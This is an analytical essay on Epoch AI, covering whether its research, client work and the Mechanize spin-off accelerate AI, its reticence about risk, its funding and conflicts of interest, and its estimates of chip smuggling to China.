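Claybrough's complaint about bottlenecks concerns Epoch's published research. The paper Sevilla mentioned is about distributed training, which means splitting the work of training a model between many chips. The chips have to keep exchanging data, and in a large enough run they spend much of their time waiting for each other. Research on where this happens can help engineers decide what to improve.

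Epoch's paper on algorithmic progress is less likely to help AI developers. It estimates how much less computing power a model needs to reach a given level of performance as methods improve, so it mostly measures inventions that developers have already made. Sevilla said that two senior people at Coefficient Giving had particularly praised the paper because it fed directly into their forecasts.

No AI company appears to have said publicly that an Epoch paper changed its plans. The largest developers have the least to learn from this research, since they run the biggest experiments and know their own costs. Sevilla argues for Epoch's data work on similar grounds, saying that most information about AI stays by default with a few people working closely on it, while everyone else gets a limited and delayed view.

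However, some of those other people can remove bottlenecks. Epoch wrote a joint report with EPRI, an electricity research institute, on how much power AI training will need. A utility that sees the demand coming can start building earlier, which would help AI companies even if they never read the report. The same goes for chip suppliers and smaller developers. This effect seems more plausible to me than Epoch teaching OpenAI something about its own training runs, but it would be very hard to trace, because utilities also hear about future demand from the technology companies that want the power.

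### Work for investors and AI companies

Epoch's clients include most of the leading American developers. Google DeepMind and xAI commissioned model evaluations in 2025, and Anthropic paid for a small benchmark pilot in 2024. Among investors, Sequoia Capital Global Equities commissioned research in 2025 on how reinforcement learning improves with more computing power, and an AI group at the hedge fund Bridgewater has consulted Epoch since 2025. These clients may receive private briefings or reports in addition to anything Epoch publishes.

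The fees show that clients expected to learn something useful, but neither Epoch nor its clients have published an example of an investment or a training decision that followed from this work. Good analysis can also discourage investment. If Epoch told a fund that a method was about to stop improving, the fund might buy fewer AI shares.

Without Epoch, these firms would still have had their own analysts, other consultants and the AI companies' sales figures. Epoch might make them somewhat better informed, but it is unlikely to be the reason a large investor notices AI. Evaluations are a little different, because an outside tester may spot weaknesses that a developer has missed. The list also includes clients who want to manage the risks. In 2026 Epoch provided technical consultations to the EU AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, and in 2025 it worked on a software engineering benchmark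 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

### Mechanize

The accusation became much louder in April 2025, when Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett announced Mechanize. They said the company would produce "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" to enable the full automation of the economy. In such an environment, a model attempts a simulated work task, a program grades the result, and training reinforces whatever succeeded. Mechanize estimated the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, its figure for total wages worldwide. Besiroglu said the company would start with white-collar work (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*).

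Accounts differ on how many people left Epoch for Mechanize. The launch announcement named three founders. Barnett had already left Epoch, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for another month or so. In June, Sevilla counted four people, Besiroglu "and three other employees". The most likely explanation is that a fourth person joined without being a founder.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, told Besiroglu that the launch looked like "approximate confirmation that Epoch research was directly feeding into frontier capability work". (Dyos quoted the remark but attributed it only to "an X user".) Habryka also wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks.

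Mechanize's launch is weak evidence that Epoch's research speeds up AI development. It shows that people who worked at Epoch wanted to automate jobs and thought they knew how, but not that AI companies had been using what Epoch published. Their skills do carry over, though, because a task with automatic grading can be used to test a model or to train one, and Epoch had run pilots for benchmarks on software engineering and remote work. Sevilla wrote that Epoch might negotiate "deals with them at a fair price" when departing staff wanted to make money from work they had done there. He did not say whether Mechanize had made such a deal.

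Mechanize went on to concentrate on reinforcement learning environments, which weakened one defence of the company. A commenter who had invested in it had said that economically useful AI worried him far less than the "geniuses in a data center" that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to want. Another participant later pointed out that better training environments would seem to help with both. Nobody has published figures on how much Mechanize's work improved any model. Erdil has since gone to work directly for a leading developer.

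Other commenters doubted that one start-up would make much difference, since new companies often announce enormous ambitions and fail, and much larger ones, such as Tesla and Alphabet, were already trying to automate various kinds of work. The market has since become crowded. In July 2026 Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build environments for training and testing AI agents, from backers who included insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). News followed two days later that Mercor had bought Deeptune, a company in the same business (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

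These deals suggest that AI companies would have found other suppliers. But they came more than a year after Mechanize's launch, so they are weaker evidence of how many suppliers there were in April 2025. An early entrant can also speed up a market that would have developed anyway. It is also hard to know what the founders would have done if they had never worked at Epoch. They might have joined an AI company sooner. Epoch gave them colleagues, a reputation and time to develop their ideas, but it did the same for Hobbhahn, who left to work on safety.

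### Is better public understanding worth the cost?

Sevilla defends Epoch's work by arguing that reliable evidence will "raise the standards of conversation and decision making elsewhere". In his reply to Claybrough, Nanda similarly saw Epoch's value as telling people where AI is likely to go.

People who worry about AI risk use Epoch's work. Sevilla said that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both rely heavily on it, although he disagrees with their perspective. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI systems take over AI research and humans may lose control. *Situational Awareness* is a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, that predicted AGI within a few years. Without public data on computing power and trends in AI, such forecasters would have had to collect their own or rely more on guesswork, and sceptics could have dismissed their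 arguments more easily.

This is a real benefit, but it doesn't necessarily outweigh the downside. A vivid forecast of powerful AI can persuade one reader to support regulation and another to buy shares in chipmakers. One critic of FrontierMath also argued that information about capabilities does less good when the organisation providing it avoids discussing risk, because the audience may not see why the information matters.

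Another participant in that discussion accepted that FrontierMath might speed up AI a little but still thought it was good on balance. They cared more about the speed of takeoff, meaning how abruptly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, than about when takeoff begins. On that view, a slightly earlier takeoff is acceptable if FrontierMath helps the public see what is coming. The critic agreed that takeoff speed mattered more but thought the warning gained was too small to justify even a slight acceleration. Neither had figures for the amount of warning or acceleration they were debating.

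### How someone could measure the effect

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much Epoch has sped up AI development. For FrontierMath, the best evidence would be OpenAI's internal records, which could show how often its researchers tested experimental models on the problems and whether they changed a training method because of the results.

An outsider could make a rougher comparison. If private access helped, OpenAI's models should have improved more on FrontierMath after autumn 2024 than rival models did, and more than they improved on mathematics tests that were equally available to everyone. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI released new kinds of reasoning models in the same months. The comparison would also miss any benefit that all the companies shared.

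To find out whether Epoch's research papers and briefings sped up AI development, someone would need to ask engineers, utilities and investors what they had planned before reading them and what they did afterwards. For Mechanize, it would help to know how much its environments improved customers' models compared with other suppliers' environments, and how soon the customers could have bought something similar elsewhere.

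A full account would then convert all of this into a common unit, such as the number of days by which a given capability arrived early, and subtract any delay caused by regulators or companies that became more cautious because of Epoch's data. That delay is just as difficult to measure. Sevilla's best example is the compute threshold in the Biden order, and he only suspects that Epoch's data influenced it.

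## Can Epoch be neutral when its staff and funders are not?

Epoch promises not to take sides when it speaks as an organisation. But a research group can also bias a debate through the subjects it avoids, the people it hires and the money it accepts, and critics have challenged Epoch on all three.

### Silence about risk

In his early-2025 reply to Claybrough, Sevilla wrote that Epoch's managers were "choosing to not talk about risks or work on risk measurement publicly". He said they disagreed about AI risk, which made it hard to write from a consensus. They also thought the subject would alienate stakeholders who were sceptical of it, and that the evidence was too weak to publish. Sevilla added that he had not cleared this account with the other managers, who might not endorse it.

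Some stakeholders had told Sevilla they hoped Epoch would build up its influence first and then speak out. He was uncomfortable with that strategy. He said that as Epoch grew, people should expect it to say roughly as much about risk as before, though it might say more if it gathered more evidence or found better ways to discuss the subject.

Claybrough objected to an episode of Epoch's podcast in which the speakers talked at length about AI replacing workers within five to ten years, without hinting that this might be dangerous. He called this "burying the lede". Sevilla answered that the speakers had discussed how biological humans might own a shrinking share of the economy, which could happen in an AI takeover or in a peaceful transition. He preferred abstractions that Epoch had studied to stories it had little confidence in.

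Nanda, who thought it was enough for Epoch to tell people where AI was heading, saw no harm in the omission. He said most listeners to such a specialised podcast already knew the arguments about AI risk, and repeating them everywhere would be "annoying and preachy". Another reader agreed that not every episode had to mention risk but thought it would be strange never to do so, because listeners might conclude that these well-informed people weren't worried and see no need to worry themselves. Someone else replied that plenty of well-informed people worry in public, so listeners can see that experts disagree and look into it themselves.

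Nanda's defence works well for the podcast but less well for Epoch as a whole, because an investor or official who knows Epoch only for its charts may not have heard the arguments elsewhere. Some of Sevilla's reasons fit with neutrality better than others. Weak evidence and internal disagreement would be equally good reasons to withhold reassuring claims. The concern about alienating sceptics favours one side, especially as Sevilla was willing to disappoint the stakeholders who wanted Epoch to speak out. Because the most outspoken staff tended to be sceptics, Epoch's silence also let them shape much of its public image.

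By 2026, Epoch was publicly measuring at least one kind of risk. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June newsletter issue, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. This result mostly concerned the ability to exploit known software flaws.

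The researchers were less sure that the model was much better at finding new flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on finding them had also risen sharply. The researchers concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, and that making them widely available would probably force developers to fix flaws much faster.

Epoch's Firefox test followed on 30 October. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, reported that the open-weight model, GLM 5.3, needed at most 48 hours for each successful attack. It failed against Chrome, although they spent about $100,000 on that attempt. They reported a previously unknown flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it before they published. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported that GLM 5.3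 scored about as high on Epoch's cyber index as the best closed models had half a year earlier.

Epoch's practice has therefore changed, at least for cyber risk. Bogaart and colleagues wrote that they expected more such attacks as open models improved. This is consistent with Sevilla's statement in 2025 that Epoch might discuss risks more if it had better evidence. Researchers can test in a sandbox whether a model can break into a browser. It is much harder to test whether future AI systems will escape human control, and the cyber studies don't try to.

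Ament and colleagues also recommended that software makers release security fixes faster and keep them private until they are ready, though this advice was for companies rather than governments and appeared in a signed newsletter piece. They did not say whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders overall, which is probably what a policymaker would most want to know.

### Should Epoch screen researchers for their views?

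After three former Epoch researchers announced Mechanize, Chris Leong, a regular writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that forecasting organisations needed to be more careful about whom they hire. He wanted them to employ people with different views to help counter bias, and he wanted outsiders to be able to share information with them freely. But he thought both depended on researchers not using what they learned to "cash in on the AI boom in an acceleratory way". He thought an employer should consider what someone might do after leaving with the skills and standing the job gave them.

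Another commenter asked how an organisation could make good forecasts about AGI if it hired only people committed to expecting it soon, since it would just repeat the views it had selected for. The commenter added that people who disagree about AI will also disagree about which actions are ethical, and may sincerely believe that a company that automates labour is good for the world. On this view, Epoch could either tolerate departures like these or accept biased forecasts.

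Others thought an employer could hire people with a wide range of forecasts who all object to speeding AI up. Some people expect AGI to take decades and still consider it very dangerous. Others put the risk as low as one in a thousand and think that is far too high.

Leong proposed something similar in a text that he had asked ChatGPT to write and said he fully endorsed. Epoch would hire people with different beliefs but use norms, or possibly contracts, to keep them from starting companies that undermined its mission. The text compared this to journalists who disagree about politics but all refuse bribes from the people they cover. It conceded that such rules would be hard to enforce, and that most people willing to accept them might already be worried about AI.

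That concession is a serious problem for the proposal. Journalists have reason to refuse bribes whatever their politics, but someone who thinks AI will be very good for the world has little reason to promise not to hasten it. A rule about conduct would therefore also filter people by their beliefs. That filtering would directly affect Epoch's work, because Epoch sometimes uses staff forecasts. The critic called Leong's contracts onerous and probably illegal. A social norm would not stop anyone unless it was strong, and then it would drive away nonconformists.

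Screening also misses a subtler bias. One participant pointed out that people who are optimistic about AI can more easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic. Even someone who is honest when hired might find it harder to change their mind once they see a lucrative company they could start. Restricting what work staff can do for a fixed period after they leave, as governments sometimes do with officials, would address this temptation more directly than asking about beliefs in a job interview, though it would probably put off some applicants.

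Leong also suggested funding a competitor to Epoch. Someone at Epoch replied that METR, the AI Futures Project and several other groups already did overlapping work, and welcomed more. Funding competitors seems more promising, because readers can compare organisations with different biases but cannot easily see how a single organisation's hiring has shaped its forecasts.

### Donors, clients and shares

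Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more. Those with published amounts come to just over $50 million:

| Donor | Total, June 2022 to October 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 |

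Coefficient Giving thus accounts for about 96% of the donations Epoch lists. Nearly half of that, $22.7 million, came in a single grant in October 2026. The list also includes Schmidt Sciences but gives no amount. Epoch doesn't publish what its clients pay, so the 96% leaves out that income.

Sevilla wrote in early 2025 that Epoch had "complete editorial control" and that he had turned down topics suggested by Coefficient Giving's staff. That is some evidence of independence, although it comes from the recipient. A donor can also influence research by choosing which subjects to fund, even if it never interferes with the conclusions. In March 2026, for example, Coefficient Giving gave $2.74 million for Epoch's public tracker of data centres. The October grant is more than four times what Epoch spent in 2025, so it could let Epoch worry less about pleasing anyone for a few years, but it also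 makes Epoch more dependent on one donor in the long run.

Epoch's other financial interests may bias it in the opposite direction. It has contracts with AI companies and invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares. An earlier funding page, Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, described the contracts and shares under the heading "Conflict of Interest". The current page discloses both without that heading. Epoch owns the shares because it expects them to rise in futures where AI matters most and its work is most needed.

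Owning the shares makes sense as a hedge, and Epoch is probably too small to move the price of a company like Nvidia. Still, it publishes estimates of chip sales and computing power while owning shares whose value depends on them, and it does not say how many it holds. The client contracts have already caused harm, because the FrontierMath agreement kept Epoch from naming OpenAI as the funder. Editorial independence over findings is of limited use to readers who cannot learn who paid for the work.

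#### Did the Mechanize founders betray Epoch's donors?

The most serious charge over money concerned the founders of Mechanize. Dickens explained why someone had called Barnett a traitor. The argument was that Barnett had accepted money from people who wanted to make AI safer and was now allegedly using the results to speed AI up. Dickens first said these donors wanted to slow AI down. After Leong objected, he changed this to say they wanted to understand trends in AI capabilities for the sake of safety. He added that he did not know which results Mechanize was using.

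Barnett denied the charge. He said Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous jobs. He said he knew of no mention of slowing AI down in the grant that had supported him. He also rejected the idea that past funding obliged him to follow a donor's views forever. Leong thought the word "meaningfully" left Barnett a lot of room to use the earlier work. Another critic suspected that grants had paid for early work on Mechanize through the founders' salaries, but could not find evidence.

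One commenter suggested a better version of the accusation, in which the obligation is temporary. A young lawyer who trains for several years at an environmental charity and then goes straight to a timber company for much more money might fairly be called a sellout, even if no contract forbids the move. The commenter would probably still not have called Barnett one. Nanda rejected the accusation against him, describing the arrangement as a beneficial trade between parties whose values partly overlapped.

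The lawyer comparison also fits Barnett poorly because he never hid his position. He had been arguing publicly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years, so his employer and its donors could have known what he thought. Dickens later put more of the blame on Epoch's founders, including Besiroglu, for either misrepresenting themselves or hiring badly.

The shift in views at Epoch also raised the question of whether it should return donations. In February 2023, it was raising funds to last until September 2025, so a donor might have given on the basis of views that Epoch's leaders no longer held when they spent the money. One commenter suggested asking whether the donor would still have given if they had known the leaders' views would change. If not, Epoch might owe a refund or have to pass the money on. The commenter compared this to a progressive campaign group that moves to the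 centre and keeps spending progressives' donations, but acknowledged that Epoch's shift was smaller and that its donors had arguably received the research they paid for. Someone else asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had recently shifted its focus to AI, would also have to return money.

Coefficient Giving's later grants are the best evidence here. It gave Epoch $26.1 million in 2026, long after Mechanize launched and Sevilla said publicly that he supported faster AI development. Leong had expected the affair to make fundraising harder for Epoch, but more than half of the total support from Coefficient Giving, Epoch's largest donor, has come since then. This doesn't prove that the earlier grants were based on a clear understanding, but it makes it hard to argue that Coefficient Giving feels cheated.

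### A test case: chip exports

Sevilla said in April 2025 that he opposed export controls, but Epoch has published a good deal of work that helps governments enforce them. This suggests that his opinion does not govern Epoch's research.

Epoch AI's April 2026 report *Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers blended two estimates. For the first, they added up chips that indictments and journalists alleged had gone missing or been diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second, they multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each might sell.

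The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light. The allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them were accurate, the total would be about 375,000 if they made up 80% of smuggling, and 3 million if they made up 10%. The researchers chose a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A researcher's politics could easily influence a judgement like that. Their estimate was higher than the earlier figure of 452,000 from ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy. Epoch AI attributes the difference largely to newer, more powerful chips, and the two ranges overlap widely.

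In September, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In an October digest, Stewart cautioned that the gap does not prove diversion. Later that month, Malaysia seized servers falsely declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Malaysia had introduced permit rules the year before under American pressure. Nothing in the Fortune article connects the seizure to Epoch.

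The director's stated opinion did not stop Epoch from publishing these studies, whose figures are useful to people who disagree with him. This is some evidence of neutrality, because an organisation run to promote his views could easily have avoided the subject. The same is true of another 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, which concludes that American controls limit how far Huawei can expand its production of AI chips.

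But it is less clear that the smuggling estimates count against Sevilla's position. A supporter of controls can use them to argue for more inspectors, and an opponent can use them to argue that too much gets past the controls for them to be worthwhile. His own objection was about concentrated power, which smuggling figures cannot settle. He may also have changed his mind since April 2025, or left the subject to colleagues who disagree with him. Epoch also has several conflicting interests, so a result that its director might dislike could still please a donor or a client.
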